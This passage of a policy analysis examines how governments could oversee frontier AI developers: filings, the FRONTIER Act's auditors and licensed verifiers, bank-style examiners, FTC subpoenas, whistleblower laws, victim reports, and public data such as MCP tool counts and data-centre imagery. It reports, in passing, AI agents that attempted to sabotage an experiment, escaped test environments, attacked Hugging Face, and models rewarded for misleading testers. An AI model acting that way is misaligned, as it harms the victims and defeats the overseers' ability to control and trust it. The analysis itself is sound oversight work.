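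The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but a factor of two matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at two years of AI progress in one year, judged by the pace of 2018 to 2024. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the new findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. METR's own comparison begins in 2024, so its factor of two is not directly comparable with the one in the policy.

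The two versions suggest that a company may be franker in a confidential document than in a public one, which supports ARI's design. But the public learned of the discrepancy because an independent reader had seen both versions and was free to describe the difference. The danger in ARI's design is that an official who received a confidential filing and then read a rosier public statement might have to stay silent, and ARI's combined report on the industry would not necessarily correct one company's claims. A law could give the regulator the right METR had to say publicly that a company's account leaves out something important, without revealing what.

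METR still had access only because Anthropic chose to grant it, and Anthropic also decided how much of the evidence the public could see. A filing law would remove the first choice, because a company would have to give officials its figures even if it did not want to.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR worked. American law already requires a company in that position to file a registration statement, Form S-1, describing its business and the main risks to it. Investors can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

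In an amended S-1 of 10 November, a document for which it could be held liable, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgement on its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The distinction did not change the result, because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. The company's public position had moved from "not yet" to "yes" within three months.

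Securities law may not be the only reason Anthropic took a position. METR had published its assessment five days earlier, and McCandlish had promised the same day that Anthropic would soon explain where it stood against its policy, so the company would probably have had to take a position anyway. The filing meant that it had to do so in a formal document, at a time when a misleading answer could have been very expensive.

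Investors and safety officials also need different information. The filing gave a conclusion without the test scores, computing figures or review rates behind it. A company has to tell investors about facts that bear on the value of their shares, so it could leave out an AI agent's failed attempt to sabotage an experiment if the episode was unlikely to affect its business. The specific events listed in Form 8-K include major acquisitions and changes of chief executive, but not a jump in research automation.

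Companies also have reason to present faster research as a strength when selling shares and to play it down when reporting to a safety regulator. Officials could compare the two accounts. If a developer told investors that AI had transformed its research but told the regulator that autonomous work had hardly grown, it would have to explain the difference. The comparison works only for companies that raise money from the public. A privately held developer such as Safe Superintelligence can describe its research to a few investors in private and does not have to file an S-1.

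## Examiners, auditors and subpoenas

A company writes its own filings, whether they go to investors, to California's emergency office or to the European Commission. It chooses which tests to run, how to describe the results and which events count as incidents. An official who has only the filing can check it for contradictions but cannot see what the company left out. For example, Anthropic's August risk report understated the pace of the company's research, and the public learned this only because METR had read a fuller version.

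Governments have three main ways to check what a company reports in its filings. Examiners are officials with standing access to a company, who can read its records and question its staff without first suspecting it of anything. Independent auditors do similar work from outside government, and the company usually pays them. An agency or congressional committee with subpoena power can demand documents and sworn testimony, but it usually does so only when it already has a specific matter to investigate.

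### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed American bill on outside audits. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a second bill from the same week, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a model that had escaped control. Senator Mark Warner had already proposed compulsory testing of models by the National Security Agency before release.

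Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would oversee companies of three sizes:

- a frontier developer, which has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations
- a large frontier developer, which over the past three years has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development
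- a very large frontier developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period

A company must meet both the revenue and spending tests to count as large. A start-up that spent $2 billion on a model for its own staff and sold nothing would have to report incidents, but would not have to register or undergo audits.

The computing threshold could leave more cases uncovered. The Under Secretary may raise it but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient. The duty to report incidents also applies only to models above the threshold. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less computation than the threshold, so it could be a covered company and still have no duty to report incidents involving those models.

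For models that do qualify, the bill covers far more than California's law. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. Theft of a model's weights counts by itself, as does loss of control, which the bill doesn't define. The Hugging Face breach did not meet California's threshold but would have a good chance of meeting the bill's.

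Large developers would also send Commerce a summary of their internal-use risks every quarter. They would register, and privately held ones would name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. If a company redacted part of a safety document before publishing it, Commerce would get the full version.

### Two kinds of auditor

Every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The company chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as the fee does not depend on the findings and neither has a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems, but the company may forbid it from taking notes or removing copies. The drafting is inconsistent about whether Commerce sees the full report. One clause gives Commerce only a redacted copy, while another entitles it to the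 full text of anything a company redacts for publication.

Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation. The Under Secretary would license these verifiers and could revoke their licences. The verifiers would judge whether a company's framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only its own staff use, so a company could no longer pass by promising little. They would report to Commerce and the company simultaneously at least every six months, so the company could not negotiate the wording first. Commerce could also order an extra assessment after an incident and see the evidence behind any report.

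The bill requires the developer to "retain" a verifier but does not specify who pays. It directs the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and sources of funding.

### After a bad finding

Suppose a verifier reports on 1 March that a company's test environments are too easy to escape. The company has until 15 March to describe how it will respond. The verifier then has seven days to say whether the planned response is adequate. By 31 March, the company must send Commerce the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted report.

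If the verifier still thinks the repair is inadequate, the bill itself does not require the company to do more. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory, but the fines of up to $1 million a day apply to missing a step, refusing access or misleading Commerce.

The Secretary of Commerce has a much stronger power if the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Companies that disobey face fines of up to $10 million a day. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants officials to have tools for closing gaps earlier. Without them, Commerce could receive repeated reports that a company's containment was poor but be unable to act until a catastrophe was imminent.

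### State law and the bill's prospects

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office says the bill would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, so section 9 may reach existing laws despite the word "new". If so, Illinois would lose its audit duty before it took effect. Section 9 has no end date, although the June draft from which the bill grew had a three-year limit.

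The override has no start date either, so it would apply immediately, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, developers might not have to report most incidents to any American regulator until 30 June. Delaying section 9 until the federal channel opened would fix this.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. It was still there in mid-September. At the time, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December. If the bill has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

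### Two other bills on reporting and access

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a narrower bill in June, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It does not provide for auditors, but it would let Commerce inspect a developer's records and subpoena testimony to check whether the company had reported what it should. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

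| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery |
| Main triggers | Access to weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, dangerous deception | Evasion of oversight, theft of weights, dangerous new capabilities, some near misses | Access to weights, loss of control, failure of safeguards |
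| Who can see company records | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Commerce officials | Licensed verifiers |
| What officials can demand | Verifiers' full reports and supporting material | Any records or testimony relevant to compliance | Verifiers' full reports and supporting material |

Moran's bill would have required a report of the Medicare breach if Commerce had designated the model as covered. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, so the report would have been due by 19 August, 22 days before the company emailed Services Australia. The bill would also require a developer to report evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer sees serious implications for security. The government could then learn of a sudden jump without waiting for the next quarterly filing on research automation.

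Its near-miss clause requires a company to report a serious incident that was reasonably likely to happen and that only luck or an outsider's action prevented. The company need not report an incident that its own safeguards stopped. This keeps routine successes out of the files, but officials would not learn which safeguards companies rely on most.

Governments could not use a report to regulate the company that filed it or as evidence against that company, but they could still act on facts they obtained elsewhere. The value of this broad protection depends on whether companies are more candid when they have it. There is better evidence on this from aviation and cybersecurity than from AI.

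### OpenAI's plan and its missing staff

OpenAI also wants Congress to require annual outside audits of large developers. Its June blueprint would have CAISI certify private assessors, who would periodically examine companies' internal models, security and monitoring, and the share of research that AI does. Once CAISI had the capacity, the most capable models would also need a government evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. OpenAI thinks a developer should be free to release its model without penalty if CAISI misses the legal deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff or computers.

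In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) warns that this requirement would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff to carry it out. If the agency could evaluate two models in 30 days and four companies each submitted one at the same time, two of the models could go on sale untested. Companies would therefore have an incentive to submit during busy weeks. Khan suggests giving an overstretched evaluator a limited extension. OpenAI has a reason for wanting a deadline, since an agency with no time limit could block a release by never finishing its evaluation, but a single fixed extension would address much of that concern.

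Khan also asks why the government should build a private auditing industry for about five frontier developers. Private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for officials to examine, as with the cloud services that federal agencies buy. With so few companies, government assessors might be quicker to set up and would have easier access to classified information. Khan accepts that the number of models and internal uses could grow enough to justify a mixture of government and private assessors.

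ARI's proposal also starts with government examiners, because no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. The examiners would check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework met federal standards. Private verifiers could take over some of the checks on whether developers followed their frameworks, one type of risk at a time, once officials had certified that enough competent verifiers existed. The government would always judge the frameworks itself and keep doing some examinations, so that its staff could tell when a verifier's work was poor. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is ARI's response to Obernolte and Trahan's bill, which relies on private verifiers from the start.

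### How bank examiners work

ARI models its examiners on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest American banks. Each bank has a dedicated team that monitors it all year. Team members read loan files, internal audits, risk models and board papers, and they interview the people who wrote them. When they find a problem, they send the bank a formal finding with a deadline for fixing it. They also rate the bank, and a poor rating can limit its expansion.

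At a frontier developer, the equivalent records would include test transcripts, alerts from monitoring tools and the decisions that followed. A resident examiner at OpenAI could have read the alert of 27 June and asked why the on-call staff let the hacking test continue. An annual auditor would have found it months later, if at all. Testing a finished model may show that it has become dangerous, but an examiner can find that the company never ran the test or ignored its result.

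Banks are not allowed to publish their examiners' findings or ratings. One reason is that news of a bad rating could cause a run on the bank. Another is that bankers hand over embarrassing documents more readily if competitors and plaintiffs cannot get them, and American law lets a bank show examiners privileged documents without giving up the privilege against anyone else. The risk of a run hardly applies to AI developers, which do not hold customers' deposits. Protecting trade secrets and not helping attackers are better reasons to keep findings about them secret. But secrecy also means that outsiders usually cannot judge the examiners' work until after a failure.

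Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Its assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021, and supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable it was becoming or made it fix the problems they did see fast enough. The bank was not among the very large banks that the Fed supervises most closely, so the case does not directly test ARI's model, but its examiners had access and had written down many of the problems. Giving examiners access to an AI developer, whose models may change more in six months than a bank does in two years, would achieve little if they could not make the developer fix the problems they found.

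Examiners can also become too close to the people they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its work. Beim's 2009 report found that staff deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Resident examiners depend on a company's goodwill for quick answers, and may come to see its problems as its managers do.

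The danger could be greater in AI, because few people outside the frontier developers know how to examine one. Khan thinks a revolving door between government and industry is nearly unavoidable, and therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before people move from one to the other. ARI would restrict such moves and rotate the examination teams. A new team needs time to learn how a company's systems work, but overlapping the teams for a few months could help.

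### The FTC's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, used existing law to question frontier developers. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. It asked for documents on their safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency also planned to seek testimony from top executives. Axios reported later that month that Anthropic's executives had received demands for testimony.

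Subpoenas can obtain what a short incident report leaves out, such as internal messages that show who knew of a problem and when. Anthropic has not said whether anyone there noticed strange network traffic in April, and the FTC might find out by subpoena. A witness who lies under oath also risks prosecution.

But the FTC was asking about incidents that had already made the news, three months after the breach of Hugging Face. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations, which explains its interest in marketing. A company that advertised strong safeguards but had weak ones may have deceived its customers, while one that promised nothing about an unreleased model may have deceived nobody, even if the model escaped repeatedly.

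A company under investigation also answers differently, because its lawyers review every document with a possible lawsuit in mind. The agency, in turn, collects what it needs to prove or drop a case. Officials who want to know whether containment is improving need the same figures every quarter, from companies with good records as well as bad ones, but the FTC has no reason to keep requesting them after it closes its case.

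The agency also has a power that comes closer to regular visibility. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to supply information for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 the FTC used it to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships, and gave them 45 days to answer. The statute permits annual reports as well as one-off ones. In the 1970s the agency used it to collect yearly figures from several hundred large manufacturers, many of which fought the demand in court. The FTC could in principle already order yearly reports on AI incidents, but it would need help interpreting them because its expertise is in competition and consumer protection.

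Congress can issue subpoenas too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming Democratic committee leaders as eager to investigate technology companies. Hearings can put a company's account on the public record, but members choose subjects partly for the attention they will get, so they may pass over a near miss that drew little publicity.

### Costs, conflicts and abuse

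Examiners would cost little compared with what the companies spend. If each of eight developers had a resident team of 15, at a full cost of $400,000 per examiner, the total would be $48 million a year, about half of the $100 million a year that the June draft would have authorised for CAISI. Each team would cost $6 million, or roughly 0.2% of the $3.3 billion a year that the smallest "very large" developer spends on AI. Recruiting examiners would be harder than paying for them, because the June draft caps technical experts' pay at the vice president's salary, well below what a leading AI company can offer. Audits would burden smaller companies more, which is why the FRONTIER Act reserves licensed verifiers for the largest.

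Companies also worry about delay. Neither the FRONTIER Act's audits nor its regular assessments hold up a release, and OpenAI's deadline is meant to keep a government test from delaying one. The new system would be slow to start. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce licensed its first verifier on the day the licensing rules were due, the largest developers would have until 30 June 2028 to retain one, and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year. Government examiners could begin sooner if Congress paid for them and the agency could hire them.

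A private auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and with so few frontier developers, losing one client could ruin it. Fathom argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods if the government can revoke the licences of those whose work fails. But competition could also reward the verifiers that are easiest to please. ARI proposes paying verifiers from a regulator-run fund, limiting how much of their income can come from one developer, and eventually having the government assign a second verifier alongside the one the company chose. Its proposals address this conflict of interest more directly than the FRONTIER Act does, though the bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether verifiers were still independent.

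The two proposals differ on how far to protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would shield them from almost all claims over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This might persuade firms to enter a market where one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them. ARI accepts limited protection at first, while the government is examining the same risks, but would withdraw it once the public depended on the verifiers' work. ARI's approach seems better, because a careless verifier that was shielded from lawsuits would have little to lose except its licence.

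Examiners would learn how several competing companies train, test and guard their models, so a thief who broke into one government office could learn a great deal about all of them. The FRONTIER Act exempts assessment reports from freedom of information requests and lets companies impose security rules on verifiers. Verifiers must disclose any limit that affected their work. Examiners could also read the most sensitive records on the company's own machines. The bill weakens these protections by letting any state attorney general opt in to receive verifiers' reports, which could put copies in 50 more offices.

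A government could also use its access to punish or favour particular companies. The FTC's chairman helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. A company might reasonably wonder whether the FTC would share its answers with others, though the dual role does not show that the subpoenas were politically motivated.

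The FRONTIER Act tries to limit such abuse by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must give written reasons for a final order and inform Congress. Officials could still restrict a model on other grounds, as they did with export controls in June. A provisional order can also last 45 days, during which courts may hear only constitutional objections. A 19-day halt like Anthropic's could therefore end before a judge considered whether the facts justified it. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it.

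## Staff, affected parties and public data as sources

An examiner who reads a company's records may learn little about an event the company never recorded. Other people hold some of the missing facts. Employees know what a report left out, and a hacked organisation has its own logs. Anyone can count the tools that programmers publish for AI agents or buy a satellite photograph of a data centre.

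Officials need staff, affected parties and public data as sources to catch false or missing reports. Outsiders, not company filings, exposed the German wiki and RubyGems episodes of 2026. Officials also need these sources to learn about uses of AI that a developer cannot see. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer has no logs of that use. Laws with a threshold of 10^26 operations also do not cover a small firm that builds agents on an older model, or a hospital that lets one of those agents read patient records.

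### What staff may disclose

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress can get AI whistleblower protection right on its first try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and a dangerous model may be legal.

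California's SB 53 partly fixes this. Any employee could already report a breach of the law, and SB 53 created new breaches to report, such as a missing incident report or a false statement about catastrophic risk. It also lets some staff, called "covered employees", report a danger that breaks no law. These are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The text, reproduced by FindLaw, requires them to have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, notes that nobody yet knows how many employees are covered, and that a danger of 49 deaths would apparently be too small to report. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to attack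 models and find flaws.

An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A court can order temporary relief before the case ends, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, so any real deterrent comes from the employee's lawsuit.

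The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects more people. According to Koivula and Koch's guide for the Future of Life Institute, it covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants, former workers, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, although some member states may be slow to apply the change. The working relationship must fall under EU law, so most staff at the American developers' headquarters are not protected. Koivula and Koch also find it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from internal deployment.

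The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (US Congress, 2025), a federal bill, would cover current and former employees and contractors of any employer, with no computing threshold, so someone at the hospital with the agent could use it. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and in August 2026 supporters were still urging Congress to pass it. It would protect reports of weak security that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, even if nobody had stolen anything, and employment contracts could not waive its protections.

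| | California | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees; for dangers that break no law, only those who handle critical safety risks | Almost anyone with a work connection under EU law | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may disclose | Breaches of law; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI; security gaps; failure to respond to a substantial danger |
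| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers; other state agencies for breaches of law | Employer or public authorities; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| Remedy | Damages, legal fees, early court orders | Reinstatement and back pay; extra damages in some countries | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
| A disclosure it would protect | A safety engineer tells the attorney general that the company has stopped the log searches its framework promises | An employee in Dublin tells a regulator that a model on sale has security too weak for the AI Act | A contractor tells a senator that a spy could easily copy the company's best model |
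| A disclosure it would not protect | A contractor tells the attorney general about the same log searches | An employee in San Francisco on a California contract reports the same weak security | An engineer reports a breach of SB 53 that breaks no federal law and poses no substantial danger |

The last entry is one of the gaps that Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to close, because states have passed most of the relevant law. They also object that an employee who reports a danger would have to show that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it, so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however weak. The bill also leaves out people who work for outside evaluators. A METR researcher who found that a developer had misreported test results would not be covered, because they would be neither the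 developer's employee nor its contractor.

New York's RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection, probably because the state's general law already offers some, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes. According to LawAI, that law covers contractors and reports of serious danger to even one person, so a contractor in New York may be better protected than one in California.

A protected disclosure also has to reach someone who can use it. The EU's AI Office runs an anonymous channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, for people with a professional connection to a model's provider. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning the person's identity. An engineer in California could apparently use it, but SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures includes no foreign regulator.

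In California, companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, while an employee's warning about a catastrophic risk goes to the attorney general. Neither office can spot a missing company report unless the two compare files. LawAI says the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a danger involves no violation of the law. According to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, the attorney general must start publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027. These summaries may at least show whether anyone is using the channel.

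SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who reported and quarterly updates for directors. LawAI thinks companies could probably work out who wrote a report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, because there are fewer possible authors. An employee who sees only part of a project may also misjudge the rest. All three laws sensibly protect employees who make reasonable mistakes, but officials should treat a tip as a reason to ask for records, not as a finding.

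### When an agent's victim reports it

People harmed by an AI agent can report what it did without knowing how the underlying model was trained. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise their memo for New York on why the state needs such reports. They argue that the RAISE Act does not equip the state to monitor open-weight models or agents, and that a threshold based on computing power is the wrong test for agents. They would instead consider how autonomously an agent works, where it is deployed and which tools it has. A small model that poses little risk when it reads a calendar poses much more when it can move money out of a bank account.

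Their second argument is that reports should come from along the whole supply chain, which would include the companies that host a model, build products on it or use it, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot observe most incidents. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Filings from the models' developers would not reveal such a worm in action.

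The memo also recommends common standards for reporting and analyzing incidents, including rules on conflicts of interest, and systems that make reporting easy. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators. That makes a victim's logs especially valuable, because neither the agent nor its developer wrote them. But if every business that used an agent had to report every oddity, a small state office would receive more reports than it could handle. New York could start by requiring reports about agents that can spend money, change records or get into other people's systems.

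California and New York must let the public report critical safety incidents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York's reports must contain the same details as California's, including whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. A victim may not know this. On 16 July, for example, Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it or whether the model was internal. A public form should therefore accept "unknown" as an answer.

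The EU has a similar gap. Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, though not anonymously. The tool does not cover Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties for general-purpose models. A company that builds its product on another company's model can report breaches of those duties through a separate channel. A company that was hacked by the model but does not build on it cannot use either route to report such a breach, though it could still write to the AI Office or call the police.

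To find an agent's owner, the victim first saves its logs, with exact times, internet addresses, accounts and commands. The address often belongs to a cloud company, which will usually name its customer only to police or a court. That customer may be a developer, a business using a developer's model or someone running an open-weight model. If the agent used a commercial model, that model's developer can search its transcripts for the victim's web address at the recorded times. In the Hugging Face case, the two companies confirmed the link by matching stolen login credentials.

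Few town councils could manage this alone. A government contact point could take the times and addresses from a victim, send them in confidence to every large developer and cloud company, and ask each to answer within a few days, though SB 53 gives California no power to require an answer. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, also mentions proposals for agent IDs, which would help websites tell agents from people. If an ID could be traced to the operator, a website could find out whom to contact. This would work for honest operators, and perhaps for an escaped test agent whose developer had built the ID into its connections, but a criminal would remove the ID. If a worm ran its model on the machines it infected, a trace would lead from one victim to the next.

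### Counting agents' tools

Stein mainly examines how governments can follow the spread of agents without asking anyone for data. Many programmers publish tools for agents, such as functions for sending an email or searching a database, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more of these tools.

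Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. After removing duplicates and servers with no stars, Stein used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove documentation and unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. The model then sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, reason about it or act on the outside world. Fourteen human experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

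The number of public tools grew about 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, and monthly server downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. Tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the whole 16 months. Software work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. About half of the downloads with location data came from the United States. By February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs that an AI had helped write them.

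The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, many of them for cryptocurrencies. The institute shared the work with the Bank of England, which could use such a trend to decide which firms to question. Public tools can also be an early sign of commercial ones. A programmer published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built in a similar feature and eight months before OpenAI did.

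However, downloads are weak evidence of use. They count installations, so they don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, and Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, to download figures. The figures also miss companies' private tools and most servers that run remotely. They become less informative each year as tools become more general-purpose, because a tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but one that controls a web browser could be used to order groceries or file false police tips. Stein adds that the method will stop working if agents start writing their own tools as they need them.

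Public servers also come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study that contacted live MCP servers, found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared between scans about 72 hours apart. An official's list from last month would include many servers that no longer exist.

### Data centres from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds large data centres from news reports, building permits and satellite images, then estimates how much computing each one holds. AI chips produce so much heat that most sites keep rows of cooling machines outside or on the roof. Analysts count the machines and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove and work out how much power the computers inside draw:

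computer power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the figure implied by a permit. Permits for backup diesel generators give a second estimate, and company statements sometimes give a third.

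A site's power use can be converted into an estimate of its chip count. Suppose its computers draw 100 megawatts and each chip is rated at 1,000 watts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by about 1.74 to allow for the rest of the equipment, so the site would hold roughly 57,000 chips. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which puts the likely range at 41,000 to 80,000 chips. That is accurate enough for a government to challenge a developer that reports a tenth as many.

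By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%. A year earlier it had put the figure at 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. The missing sites probably include many under 100 megawatts, which matter more as training becomes more efficient. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, which could perform 10^25 operations in about a month, needs only around 12 megawatts. Epoch AI's cooling estimate also does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

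A photograph also does not show who is using the chips. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from cloud companies on terms that are often secret, and Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell which customer uses a site or how much of it. Reports from cloud providers on their customers would identify the user.

### Counting jobs lost to AI

Employment data could show where AI is doing work that people used to do, including at companies no AI law covers. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies and federal agencies tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many posts they had left empty, because of AI. Since March 2025 New York has asked employers on its form for announcing mass layoffs whether automation was a reason, but almost no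 employer said yes in the first year.

That could mean that AI was eliminating few jobs, that employers didn't want to report the ones it eliminated, or that they didn't know. For example, a call centre might have 1,000 staff when it installs a chatbot in January and 700 by December. If its customers made 15% fewer calls that year for unrelated reasons, about 150 of the jobs would probably have gone anyway, and the chatbot might account for the other 150. But if 240 people left voluntarily and the company didn't replace them, it laid off only 60 and could plausibly attribute all or none of those layoffs to AI. A form that covers only layoffs would miss the 240 unfilled posts. The Senate bill would include them but leave the company to decide which ones were due to AI.

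Employers can have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. One chief executive may credit AI for cuts that followed years of overhiring, because investors like to hear it, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of public anger. Even a willing organisation may be unsure what counts as using AI. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found that when New York State first asked its agencies which AI uses could directly affect the public, only 13 of roughly 100 reported any, and several prominent projects were missing.

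It would be better to ask employers for facts and let statisticians work out the causes. A company can say how many people it employs in each occupation, how many joined and left, and when it introduced an AI system for which tasks. Statisticians could then compare a call centre that introduced a chatbot with similar ones that did not. The comparison would be imperfect, since a company that buys a chatbot may already have been planning cuts, but it would not depend on the employer's explanation for job losses.

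### A model that only its developer has seen

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is far better than any public one at designing pathogens, and only a few of its staff can use it. A satellite image might show the data centre, but not whether its chips were training the model or answering customers' questions. Even a perfect count of chips would be a poor guide to the model's abilities, because Anthropic trained some frontier models with less than 10^26 operations. The model's tools are private, so Stein's method would not find them. The model has harmed nobody, so no victim will report it.

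By contrast, any government can download an open-weight model on the day of release and test it for as long as it likes, but it can't see who else is running the model or why.

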